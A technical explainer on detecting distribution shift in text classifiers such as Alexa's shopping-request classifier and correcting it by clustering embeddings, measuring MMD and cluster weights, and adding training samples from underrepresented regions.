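# Correcting distribution shift by adding training samples from underrepresented regions

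## The problem and the remedy in outline

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Most classifiers learn to do this from a training set, a collection of examples labeled with the correct category. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the inputs the classifier receives in use. It is common and tends to reduce accuracy. One remedy is to find the kinds of input that the training set hardly covers, add examples of them, and retrain the classifier.

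Much of the early evidence for this remedy comes from voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. In *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data*, Khaki, Aditya and colleagues (2023) describe a classifier at Amazon that receives the text of a spoken request, accepts the request if it concerns shopping (searching for an item, buying it or checking its price) and rejects it otherwise. They trained the classifier on about 800,000 labelled requests and tested it on about 150,000 others.

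Those 800,000 requests are the training data. The production data are the requests that customers make after launch, and they usually come without correct labels, since nobody tells the assistant whether a customer wanted to buy something. Training and production data can differ from the first day, because people collect examples selectively. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe someone who collects handwritten characters and throws out the illegible ones. People write some characters illegibly more often than others, so the set ends up with too few of those characters. Requests also change after launch. Le, Garrido Ramas and colleagues, in *De-biasing training data distribution using targeted data enrichment techniques*, point to changing topics, seasons and users, and to new devices whose features prompt new requests. Khaki and colleagues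 tracked their shopping classifier through about three years of monthly data, and it tended to do worse in months whose requests differed more from the training data.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Let x be an input and y its correct label. P(x) is the distribution of inputs, and P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input. Whether extra samples can help depends on which of these has changed.

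Under covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose the company launches a kitchen device, and requests like "add oat milk to my basket" go from rare to frequent. These requests are still labeled as shopping, but the training set has very few of them. Adding samples suits this case best, because every old example remains correct and the new ones only fill a gap.

Label shift, called target shift in Kimura and Hino's (2024) *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, the share of shopping requests might rise from 5 percent in June to 15 percent in December, while customers word those requests the same way. This has little effect on the classification of clear requests but matters for ambiguous ones. "Find wireless headphones" may come from someone who wants to connect a device or buy one,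 and by Bayes' rule the odds that it concerns shopping more than triple between June and December. A model fitted to June's odds will reject too many such requests in December.

Concept drift is a change in P(y | x) itself. Suppose the company decides that "where is my parcel?", which used to go to the notification software, now belongs to shopping. The same question now has the opposite label. Adding new samples alone would leave contradictory labels in the training set, so someone has to relabel or remove the old samples. Concept drift is also hard to notice, because customers may ask about parcels as often as before, in which case comparing unlabelled inputs would not reveal the change. Tamang and colleagues use the broader term "semantic shift", which also covers categories that did not exist at training time. Real shifts often combine more than one type of shift.

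### Why errors gather where examples are scarce

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Each example counts once in that average, so frequent kinds of request dominate it. Similarly, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, start from the observation that the overall loss for a population is the average of its groups' losses, weighted by each group's share. A model that gets every kitchen request wrong loses only 1 percentage point of training accuracy if those requests make up 1 percent of the training data, but it loses 12 points in production if they make up 12 percent of the data there. Voice assistants are prone to such imbalance. According to Wang, Balazs and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating imbalanced classifiers with focal loss*, requests to play music or set a timer get about ten times the traffic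 of other skills, which can easily lead a model to overfit to the common categories and make unreliable, mostly overconfident predictions.

A heavier weight on the rare examples would correct the average. It would not correct for chance. Suppose that 70 percent of requests beginning with "get me" concern shopping. In a sample of n such requests the observed share typically misses the true one by √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), which is about 14 percentage points for 10 requests and 1.4 points for 1,000. A model that has seen ten examples has little to go on, and counting each of them twelve times does not make them more informative. Rolf and colleagues put the whole relation into a scaling formula for the expected loss on a group g:

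loss on g ≈ σ² · n_g^(−p) + τ² · n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the number from all groups together. The exponents p and q set how fast the two terms shrink. σ² measures how much the group depends on its own data, τ² measures how much it depends on everyone's, and δ is the loss that no amount of data removes (σ, τ and δ can differ from group to group). Returns diminish as n_g grows, and a group with a small σ² gains little from more examples of its own, however few it has. In their experiments, weighting rare groups more heavily could help, but it helped less than starting with a well-composed training set. This is the main argument for finding new samples rather than repeating old ones.

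Field evidence that scarcity causes errors is suggestive but not conclusive. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2022) reports that the postal areas where a production speech recogniser did worst supplied less than 1 percent of its training data, and hypothesises that underrepresentation is the cause. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied the share of one subgroup in a fixed-size training set from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten percentage points. In a clear counterexample, a chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not this further training included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source when its further training included none from that source. Thin coverage is therefore a reason to check a region for errors, but does not establish that they are there.

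### Embeddings and k-means clustering

Finding underrepresented kinds of requests depends on measuring how similar requests are to each other. Shared words are a poor guide, because "order more kibble" and "buy dog food" are similar requests with no words in common, while "play a dog sound" shares a word with the second but is unrelated to either. The usual solution is an embedding, a vector that represents an input so that similar inputs lie close together. A neural network called an encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers (384 of them, for one encoder that Khaki and colleagues tried). These numbers work like map coordinates, but in 384 dimensions instead of two, and the distance between two sentences is the straight-line distance between their points.

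In *Unsupervised training data reweighting for natural language understanding with local distribution approximation*, Garrido Ramas, Le and colleagues (2022) warn that standard encoders built on BERT, a widely used language model, may not give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. They used Sentence-BERT, a modified version of BERT trained further to do this.

Once the requests are points, k-means clustering sorts them into groups. The user picks the number of groups, K, and the algorithm places K centres at random. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its assigned points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Take the points 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line, with K = 2 and starting centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, the point 1 is assigned to the centre at 1, and the other three are assigned to the centre at 2, which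 then moves to their average, 7. The point 2 is now nearer to 1 than to 7, so it joins the first group. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, and the next round changes nothing. The procedure is the same for thousands of points in hundreds of dimensions, although different starting centres can then lead to different groups.

Le and colleagues run k-means on training and production requests pooled together. K-means doesn't use labels, so it can include the unlabeled production requests. Each resulting cluster serves as a region of the input space, and a region is underrepresented if its share of the training data is smaller than its share of the production data. The cluster weight is the ratio of the production share to the training share. Counting requests by category would be simpler but would miss variation within each category. Garrido Ramas and colleagues observe that requests in the same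 category can use very different forms of language, such as slang and formal speech. A training set can therefore have the right proportion of shopping requests but almost none phrased in slang.

### False accepts and false rejects

The shopping classifier can wrongly accept a request (a false accept) or wrongly reject one (a false reject). The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of requests it should reject that it accepts instead, and the false reject rate (FRR) is the share of requests it should accept that it rejects instead.

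The two rates have different denominators. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 requests are about shopping. If the classifier rejects 100 of those, the FRR is 10 percent. If it also accepts 450 of the other 9,000, the FAR is 5 percent. Even with this low FAR, one in three of the 1,350 accepted requests has nothing to do with shopping. Neither rate means much alone, because a classifier that rejects everything has a FAR of zero. Most classifiers output a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which a request is accepted. Lowering the threshold generally reduces false rejects and adds false accepts. A threshold and the two rates it produces are called an operating point.

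The terms also change meaning from one system to another. In a detector that listens for an assistant's name, accepting means waking the device, so a television advertisement that wakes it is a false accept. *Wakeword Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes how the model on the device determines which audio becomes available for later training and testing, so its mistakes affect the data meant to correct them. In a filter that screens messages for dangerous content, "accept" may mean letting a message through, in which case a false accept is a dangerous message that got past. It may also mean recognising a message as dangerous, in which case a false accept is a harmless message that the filter blocked. A reported false accept rate (FAR) cannot be interpreted without knowing which outcome counts as accepting.

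### The procedure and where it came from

For the shopping classifier, the whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Test for shift. Compare recent production requests with the training data and ask whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, and whether it is of a kind that new samples could repair.
2. Locate the regions. Cluster both sets together and look for clusters, such as the kitchen requests, where training examples are scarce.
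3. Obtain samples for those regions and label them. People can do the labelling, or a stronger model can, at the risk of wrong labels that make the classifier worse.
4. Retrain the classifier on the old and new examples together.
5. Evaluate the new classifier against the old one on requests that played no part in the training, looking at false accepts and false rejects both.

This procedure comes partly from statistics, where Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) introduced importance weighting as a correction for covariate shift. Each training example gets the weight w(x) = P_production(x) / P_training(x), so an example of a request type that is twelve times as common in production as in training counts twelve times. If P(y | x) has not changed, the expected weighted loss on the training data equals the expected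 unweighted loss on production data. However, Kimura and Hino explain that the weighted estimate becomes numerically unstable when samples are few. Statisticians are still working on the method; *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) addresses the case in which the weights have no upper limit.

The cycle of selecting, labelling and retraining comes from active learning. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes active learning as letting the learning algorithm choose which examples are labelled, and traces the version that selects from a large unlabelled pool to work by Lewis and Gale in 1994. In his two-class toy problem, training on 30 randomly chosen examples gave 70 percent accuracy, while training on 30 chosen by uncertainty sampling, which selects the inputs the model is least certain about, gave 90 percent.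 The clustering procedure instead selects inputs that the training set lacks, which uncertainty sampling can miss because the model may be confident but wrong about them. *Active Data Sampling and Generation for Bias Remediation* (2025) also addresses coverage, and adds generated data to the selected samples.

Researchers at Amazon combined these ideas for voice assistants. In 2022 Garrido Ramas and colleagues computed importance weights from clusters of embedded requests and used them to repeat or drop existing training examples. Le and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, instead fetched new requests for the clusters that had too few. In 2023 Khaki and colleagues tested this kind of addition, which they called "bias reduction", on a larger model that handles many types of request. They compared it with their own method, which skips the clustering and picks the production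 samples that differ most from the training data. Both methods cut false accepts well below the original model's, and their own did slightly better.

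## Testing whether the data has shifted and whether new samples could help

Labelling new samples costs money, so the test for shift comes first. This test can use unlabelled requests to check whether production data differ from the training data by more than chance would explain. Testing whether new samples could correct the shift usually requires some labels.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

A widely used distance between two sets of data is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed into a set of statistical tests. The idea is to look for a smooth function that is as high as possible on one sample and as low as possible on the other. The gap between its two averages is the MMD. Its square has a simple formula:

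MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two random training requests, y and y′ are two random production requests, and E is the average over all such pairs. The kernel k measures how similar two embeddings are. The first term is the average similarity within the training data, the second within the production data, and the third between the two sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, production requests are as similar to training requests, on average, as training requests are to each other, and the terms cancel.

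The usual kernel is Gaussian, k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²), which equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ determines how far apart two embeddings can be and still count as similar. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) follows a common rule of thumb and sets σ² to the median squared distance between pairs in a pooled sample. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are identical.

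The kitchen requests make up 1 percent of the training data and 12 percent of production data. Suppose, for simplicity, that similarity is 1 between two kitchen requests or two other requests, and 0 between a kitchen request and any other. The three averages are then 0.9802, 0.7888 and 0.8724, so MMD² = 0.9802 + 0.7888 − 2 × 0.8724 = 0.0242. A rarer group that grows from 0.1 to 1.2 percent also has a cluster weight of 12, but its MMD² is 0.000242, one hundredth as large. MMD reflects absolute changes in share, so a low value does not rule out a small region that the training set hardly covers.

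### Is the difference larger than chance?

Two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, so a raw MMD means little until it is compared with the values expected by chance. *Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels* (2017) describes the standard way to make this comparison. The test pools the two samples, randomly splits the pool into two new groups, and computes the MMD between them. Repeating this many times shows how large the MMD gets by chance. If the MMD between the original samples exceeds 95 percent of these values, the test rejects the hypothesis of no shift.

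*Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) reports test results for synthetic embeddings, with 500 in each group. Without drift, the MMD was 0.000 and the p-value (the probability of an MMD at least this large by chance) was 0.98. Mild drift gave an MMD of 0.056 and severe drift 0.266, both with p-values below 0.001. The MMD therefore shows how severe the drift is, which the p-value hardly does. This matters for a voice assistant because it can supply almost any number of production requests, and with enough of them even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant.

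With small samples, by contrast, a test can miss a real shift. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of MMD with a learned kernel on heart-disease records from different hospitals, with the false alarm rate set at 10 percent. It detected the shift in 9 percent of trials with 10 production samples, which is no better than the false alarm rate, and in 27 percent with 50 samples.

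Kernel choice also critically affects a two-sample test's performance, according to *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (2021), and *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the same samples can give different results under different representations. Khaki and colleagues compared four text encoders and found them broadly similar, though the sentence encoders and larger models tended to detect drift sooner.

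### The algorithm of Khaki and colleagues

Khaki and colleagues adapted MMD to large collections of text. Their algorithm works as follows.

1. Shuffle the training requests and the production requests. Cut each set into mini-batches (of 64 requests, in one of their experiments) and represent each mini-batch by the average of its embeddings.
2. Take a window of β consecutive averages from each set (β was 32 in that experiment) and compute the MMD between the two windows.
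3. Pool the two windows, as if there were no drift. Draw averages from the pool at random with replacement, split the draw into two halves and compute the MMD between them. Repeat this K times (50 in that experiment) and record the median. This resampling is the bootstrap.
4. Slide both windows along by one and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the data run out.
5. Return the window with the highest MMD from step 2 as the samples causing the drift, and the mean of the medians from step 3 as the amount of drift.

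The drift amount in step 5 is unusual because it is an average of the chance values from step 3. The published algorithm uses the real MMD values from step 2 only to pick a window, whereas a standard test would compare them with the chance values. The average can still grow with the shift, because pooling two sets that lie far apart gives a more spread-out pool, and random halves of such a pool tend to differ more. But it has no significance level, so someone has to choose an alarm threshold separately.

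Averaging saves a lot of computation. MMD compares every item with every other, so its running time grows with the square of the sample size, and replacing every 64 requests with their average cuts the number of pairs by a factor of about 4,000. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) also uses batches to save time, and applies a t-test to the distances between them, which avoids the many repetitions of a permutation test. In Khaki and colleagues' version, averaging hides the variety inside a mini-batch. If production gains equal numbers of very terse and very wordy requests, and these lie on opposite sides of the old centre, the averages barely move. MMD on the individual requests could detect that change.

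### How precisely can a shuffled batch point to a region?

Windows can't single out one kind of request very precisely. After shuffling, every window is a random sample of the production data, so all windows have nearly the same composition. With the settings above, a window covers 32 × 64 = 2,048 production requests. If 12 percent of production requests concern the kitchen, a window holds 246 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 15. Even a window three standard deviations above the average would hold only about 290, or 14 percent of its requests.

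*Localizing Global Discrepancies* (Dorigo, 2026) derives the general relation for particle physics, where the task is to find the collision events responsible for an anomaly in a large sample. Fixing one event in a batch of m changes the expected squared MMD by 2/m times that event's contribution. For a batch of 2,048, this factor is about a thousandth, and the random make-up of the rest of the batch easily hides the change. Averaging over very many random batches recovers the signal. With 5 million batches of 1,000 events, Dorigo's best estimator had a correlation of 0.9993 with the correct event scores. Khaki and colleagues' algorithm picks a single window rather than averaging over many batches.

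For MMD, there is a shortcut that needs no batches at all. Gretton and colleagues define a witness function, which for any request t is proportional to

w(t) = average similarity of t to production requests − average similarity of t to training requests

The value of w(t) is high where production requests are dense and training requests are scarce. Ranking individual production requests by w(t) would therefore identify that region much more directly than returning a window. Khaki and colleagues lowered the false accept rate by retraining on the samples their method selected, but they did not compare these with a random draw of production requests, so part of the gain may come simply from adding recent data.

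### What three years of monthly data can prove

The same team tested whether their drift figure tracks a model's performance, using the shopping classifier and its three years of monthly data. For each month, they computed the drift from the development data and two measures of performance, cross-entropy and AUC. Cross-entropy is a loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the model scores a random shopping request higher than a random request of another kind.

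MMD had a correlation of 76.9 percent with cross-entropy and −65.2 percent with AUC, so more drift went with higher loss and worse ranking. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line relation with MMD accounts for 59 percent of the variation in cross-entropy and 43 percent of the variation in AUC. Khaki and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their method can "accurately predict model regression", meaning a loss of performance.

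First, MMD rose over the three years while AUC fell, and any two series with a trend will correlate even if they are unrelated. If the company had gradually changed its definition of a shopping request, performance would have fallen over the same period for a reason that MMD does not measure. A better check would be whether AUC dropped in the same months that MMD jumped. The published correlations do not separate these month-to-month changes from the shared trend.

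There are also only about 36 data points. Even if the months were independent, the true correlation with AUC could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to −0.8. Neighbouring months are probably not independent, so the range is probably wider.

Another problem is that MMD responds to changes in class frequencies. Khaki and colleagues showed this with news articles and Yelp reviews. They started with two equally common classes and changed only their shares in the target data, and MMD rose as the shares moved away from 50 percent. A busy shopping season could therefore raise MMD. It could also raise cross-entropy, because the model's predicted probabilities would still reflect the old class frequencies. AUC does not depend on how common each class is, which may partly explain why it correlates less strongly with MMD than cross-entropy does, though with so few months of data the difference could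 also be chance.

Other data confirm that inputs can drift without harming the model's performance. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) found that MMD with a learned kernel caught most of seven harmful shifts but also raised a false alarm every time on five of seven harmless ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore tests for a rise in the model's loss instead of a change in its inputs. The monthly correlations are decent evidence that a rising MMD justifies labeling some recent requests and looking at the errors, but not that new samples would remove those errors.

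### Matching the remedy to the type of shift

New samples suit covariate shift best, where the inputs change but the correct labels stay the same. To check that the labels still hold, a team can have annotators relabel a few hundred old training requests under the current rules, without seeing the old labels. If old and new labels agree about as well as two annotators normally do, the rules have not changed for those requests. Annotators who see only the text cannot tell whether customers now mean something different by an ambiguous phrase, so this check can miss such changes.

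A team can often correct **label shift** without retraining the model. When the share of shopping requests rises from 5 percent in June to 15 percent in December, the odds that a request is a shopping request rise by the same factor, 3.35, for every wording. If the model's scores are accurate probabilities for June, the team can multiply the odds by 3.35 or, equivalently, lower the acceptance threshold from 0.5 to 0.23, then move it back in January. Retraining on December's requests would take more work to produce the same odds, which would be wrong again in January.

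The new share can even come from unlabelled data, provided that the shift really is pure label shift and the error rates are known. Let a be the share of requests that the model accepts, and let π be the unknown share of shopping requests. Then

a = (1 − FRR) × π + FAR × (1 − π)

If a model has an FRR of 10 percent and a FAR of 5 percent and accepts 17.75 percent of December's requests, the estimate of π is 15 percent. If customers have also changed how they phrase their requests, the two error rates are no longer valid, so the estimate isn't either.

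Correcting **concept drift** requires new labels, and often the removal of old ones. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 copies of "where is my parcel?" from before the policy change, all labelled as not shopping, and a team adds 200 new copies labelled as shopping. A model that fits these data well will put the probability of shopping at 200 / 1,200, or 17 percent, and will keep rejecting the question at a threshold of 0.5. The team would need more than 1,000 new copies to raise the probability above 0.5, so relabelling or deleting the old copies is less work.

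These cases can occur together. The kitchen device brings new kinds of request, and if most of them are grocery orders, it also raises the share of shopping requests. New samples from the kitchen region fix the first problem, but they fix the second only if the training set ends up with the same class frequencies as production, so the threshold needs to be checked again after retraining.

### When only the labels change

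If concept drift leaves P(x) unchanged, the MMD is zero and every importance weight is 1, so weighting has no effect. This follows from the definitions, so a better encoder or a larger sample of unlabelled requests would not change it.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied selective predictors, which answer only when a confidence score passes a threshold and otherwise abstain. A predictor's precision is the share of its answers that are correct, and its coverage is the share of inputs it answers. They aimed to certify a precision of at least 90 percent from a limited number of labels. One test used classifiers that sort requests to an assistant by intent. Some requests were out of scope, meaning they matched none of the available intents.

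When the researchers raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30 percent, a form of label shift, the precision of the old threshold fell to 75.3 percent. Reweighting with the exact class ratios restored precision to 93.5 percent, but coverage was only 45.5 percent. In practice a team would have to estimate the ratios, and reweighting with estimated ratios gave a precision of 86.7 percent, which missed the target, at a coverage of 68.7 percent.

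They then left the inputs alone and turned some of the confident correct answers into errors. At 5 percent severity, setting a new threshold on freshly labelled data brought precision back to 91.3 percent, with 51.7 percent coverage. At 10 percent severity, the procedure never certified any threshold. This is not very surprising, because a system that is wrong on about a tenth of its most confident answers already makes about as many errors as a 90 percent target allows. Monitoring was slow even with labels for 5 percent of the traffic. It detected a milder shift of 2.5 percent within 2,000 probes only 11.3 percent of the time.

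The researchers imposed these errors artificially and used the fresh labels only to choose a new threshold. Retraining might achieve more where the new errors follow a pattern, as with the parcel question, because a model can learn the pattern from corrected examples. But retraining would also need fresh labels, and a team that monitors only unlabelled inputs would see no reason to collect them.

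### When retraining pays

Companies often retrain models on a fixed schedule instead of testing whether the data has shifted. *Towards Need-Based Spoken Language Understanding Model Updates* (Do, Gaspers and colleagues, 2022) examines how much of this retraining Amazon could skip for Alexa. Alexa had a separate model for each domain, such as music or video, to identify what the user wanted and the details of the request, such as the song and artist. The paper counts a model as having drifted if its error rate on recent data exceeds its error rate on the data used to test it during development by more than a set threshold.

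Recent data had no human labels when the decision to retrain was due, so Do and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether the error rate had risen, using signals that don't require labels. They had 234 past cases to train it on, 100 for one model architecture and 134 for another. The 17 candidate signals included distances between average embeddings, differences in vocabulary and changes in the model's confidence. Feature selection usually kept one to four signals, and the only one it kept every time was the change in confidence about the details of requests. This suggests that input distance alone is not the best way to tell when a model needs retraining.

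In the first group of 100 cases, the error rate had not risen in 45, so picking models to leave alone at random would be right 45 percent of the time. When the best version of the detector left a model alone, it was right 75.8 percent of the time, so about one in four of those models would still have become worse, if only slightly.

They then ran a live experiment for 10 days. One version of Alexa had all its domain models retrained, while the other kept the old model in roughly half of the domains, selected using the detector. The second version showed no significant increase in any of the error measures, and the GPU cost of training these models was 46.4 percent lower. The team did not test a version that kept every old model, because they did not want to expose customers to that risk. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that little had changed since the last release, and that keeping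 a random half of the old models would have given the same result.

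## Clustering training and production data to find underrepresented regions

A test such as MMD reduces the comparison to one number. To collect samples, a team also needs to know which kinds of request are underrepresented in the training set, and by how much. Le and colleagues work this out with a "data shift model", a list of clusters with a weight for each.

### The cluster weight

The algorithm runs as follows.

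1. Embed the training requests and a recent sample of production requests with the same encoder.
2. Pool the two sets and run k-means on the pool, ignoring which set each request came from.
3. Count the training and production requests in each cluster and compute its weight:

w = (production count / training count) × (training total / production total)

The second factor corrects for the different sizes of the two sets, so w equals the cluster's share of production data divided by its share of training data. Suppose a team has 10,000 training requests and 5,000 production requests, and k-means sorts them into three clusters.

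| Cluster | Training requests | Production requests | Training share | Production share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 2,000 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| B | 3,500 | 1,500 | 35% | 30% | 0.86 |
| C | 500 | 1,500 | 5% | 30% | 6 |

Cluster C is six times as common in production as in training. Shares add up to 100 percent, so a shortage of one cluster in the training data lowers the weights of others. A and B can therefore have weights below 1 without their examples being harmful.

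The weight is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how much traffic a cluster has. It makes sense to look at the difference in shares too, which is 25 points for C. The weight isn't a number of samples either, but Le and colleagues' retrieval step fetches the w most similar requests for each cluster. That would be only six for C, so they presumably scaled the weights up first.

Le and colleagues' experiments support choosing samples this way. They added recent requests, labelled by a model, to the training data of two commercial voice assistants and measured the semantic error rate, which counts mistakes about what the user wants and the details of the request. Selecting requests with the data shift model lowered the error rate by 4.59 percent in German and 1.74 percent in Portuguese, relative to a model trained without additions. Selecting them randomly from live traffic raised it by 1.26 and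 0.46 percent. The test sets were large (over a million German requests and over 500,000 Portuguese ones), but the paper does not report how much the results vary between training runs, which matters for differences this small.

### What the weight assumes

Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered-Importance Sampling*, use the same ratio at Apple to choose training text for specialised language models. Their derivation shows when the ratio is valid. A model's average loss in production is the sum, over all clusters, of the cluster's production share times the loss within it. If the requests in a cluster are alike whichever set they come from, the loss within it is the same for both sets, and

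production loss = Σ production share × loss = Σ w × training share × loss

Suppose a classifier gets 5 percent of requests wrong in clusters A and B and 40 percent wrong in C. Its error rate on new requests is 6.75 percent with the training mix, where C makes up 5 percent of requests, and 15.5 percent with the production mix, where C makes up 30 percent. Applying the cluster weights to the errors in each cluster converts the first rate into the second, as importance weights do for single examples.

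The assumption fails when a cluster is too broad. The kitchen requests make up 100 of the 10,000 training requests and 600 of the 5,000 production requests, so their weight is 12. K-means may put them in the same cluster as older kinds of grocery order, say 1,900 in training and 950 in production. The merged cluster has 2,000 training and 1,550 production requests, so its weight is only 1.55. The shortage of kitchen requests is just as severe but is barely visible in the weights. A team that adds random samples from this cluster will mostly add kinds of grocery order it already has.

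K-means tends to merge small groups into large clusters because it minimizes the average squared distance between points and their centres, and a small group contributes little to that average. One check is to run k-means again inside each large cluster and see whether the parts have very different weights. Another is to train a small classifier to distinguish a cluster's training requests from its production requests. If it does much better than chance, the two sets differ inside the cluster and the cluster's weight is misleading.

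### A drift measure based on clusters

Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, use clusters to measure how much the data has drifted overall. They run k-means on the baseline data only, assign each production text to the nearest of the resulting centres, and compare the two sets of shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m)

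Here p is a cluster's baseline share, q is its production share, and m is the average of the two. The result is 0 if every cluster has the same share in both sets and 1 if no cluster contains texts from both. For the shares of A, B and C above, the result is 0.087, and C contributes about 82 percent of that.

Fixed centres make one day's figure comparable with the next. But clustering the baseline alone is less suitable for finding gaps, because a new kind of request is assigned to the nearest existing cluster. Pooling the baseline and production data before clustering, as Le and colleagues do, lets new requests form their own cluster.

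A divergence of 0.087, like a raw MMD, is hard to interpret without a reference. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) uses distances between average embeddings to compare a text collection's drift over time with the gap between separate collections. It finds that the two can be about equally large. A voice assistant team could similarly use the divergence between two ordinary months as its reference.

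### How many clusters?

Using few clusters hides small regions inside large ones, but using many leaves too few requests in each cluster for a reliable count. *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?* (2024) illustrates the first problem using texts from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers. When general web text was divided into 4 clusters, 95 percent of the arXiv texts fell into a single cluster. With 1,024 clusters, no cluster held more than 29 percent of them.

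Grangier and colleagues tried 64, 4,096, about 260,000 and 16.7 million clusters, and 260,000 worked best in most of their experiments. At 16.7 million, the model overfitted: it predicted the exam questions used to set the weights better than other questions from the same exam, which happened at no other setting. They used a web collection of over 30 trillion tokens (word fragments), so their results don't show how many clusters to use for 15,000 requests, but choosing the number involves the same trade-off. According to *Dynamic Gradient Alignment for Online Data Mixing* (2024), the number of clusters with a weight above zero cannot exceed the number of target samples. With 500 production requests and 1,000 clusters, at least half of the clusters get a weight of zero, even if customers make requests that belong in them.

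Garrido Ramas and colleagues set K to the square root of the total number of requests. For 15,000 requests, that gives 122 clusters with about 123 requests each. Gupta and colleagues suggest increasing K as long as every cluster still holds enough data. In their tests, sensitivity to drift stopped improving much beyond 6 to 10 clusters. But most of these tests changed the shares of whole categories, such as science or religion, which a few clusters can separate. Ten clusters may be enough to detect drift, but they are probably too few to find the kitchen requests.

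The exact value of K matters less than its order of magnitude. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) found that setting K 10 or 20 percent above or below the true number of categories had only minor effects on how well the clusters matched those categories. Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Moving Past Single Metrics*, clustered 30,000 political Twitter biographies at every K from 1 to 20 and argue that no single K is optimal. They recommend tracking how clusters split as K grows. For each cluster, they calculate the largest share of its members that came from one cluster at the previous K. A value near 1 means the new cluster split cleanly from an existing one, while a low value means it gathered members from several.

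The size of the production sample also matters. Garrido Ramas and colleagues drew a sample as large as the training set. If a team pools 800,000 training requests with 5,000 from production, the training data determine almost all the cluster centres, and a region that exists mainly in production may not get its own centre.

### Choosing an encoder

Gupta and colleagues compared six ways of representing text. They changed the mix of topics in two datasets by known amounts, used reviews from later years in a third, and checked how strongly the drift measure responded. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, did poorly throughout. Standard BERT was inconsistent, as was TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight. Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI embedding models did well, but none of the three was always best. A random selection of about 256 components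 gave most of the benefit, so the good results did not depend on large vectors.

Later comparisons also favour encoders trained to represent whole sentences, but no single encoder was best in all of them. Grangier and colleagues got better results with Sentence-BERT than with a method based on word counts, at every number of clusters. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran k-means with ten sentence encoders on a mixture of newspaper articles and summaries of US Congress bills. They measured purity, the share of texts that belong to the main topic of their cluster. GIST-small, one of the small encoders, had the highest purity (0.380), and the much larger E5-large had the lowest (0.224).

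*Data Curation Matters* (2025) found large differences between four newer encoders under distribution shift. Classifiers using the best one, Zeta, beat standard methods for tabular data on a score that weights every class equally, while those using Linq did worse than the standard methods. In tests on computer code, *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) found that no model was consistently better than the others at detecting shifted inputs. For shifts over time, distance in the encoder's space was the best signal, but its AUC was only 67.6 percent (chance is 50 percent).

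These results make it hard to choose an encoder from a published ranking. A team can test encoders more directly by removing most requests of one known kind from a copy of the training set and leaving the production sample unchanged. It can then check which encoders lead to a cluster with a high weight that consists mainly of those requests.

### Clusters that follow length or format

An embedding also reflects properties unrelated to what a customer wants, such as the length of the text. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and measured the average similarity between their embeddings. With DeBERTa, a relative of BERT with no special training for sentence similarity, it rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, a sentence encoder, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612.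 Only mpnet, another sentence encoder, stayed nearly flat, between 0.125 and 0.151.

Other encoders vary just as much in how strongly they encode text length. In *SPARTA* (2025), one of the 768 dimensions of the SONAR encoder had a correlation of −0.956 with text length. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no strong correlation with length in any dimension of the encoder it tested.

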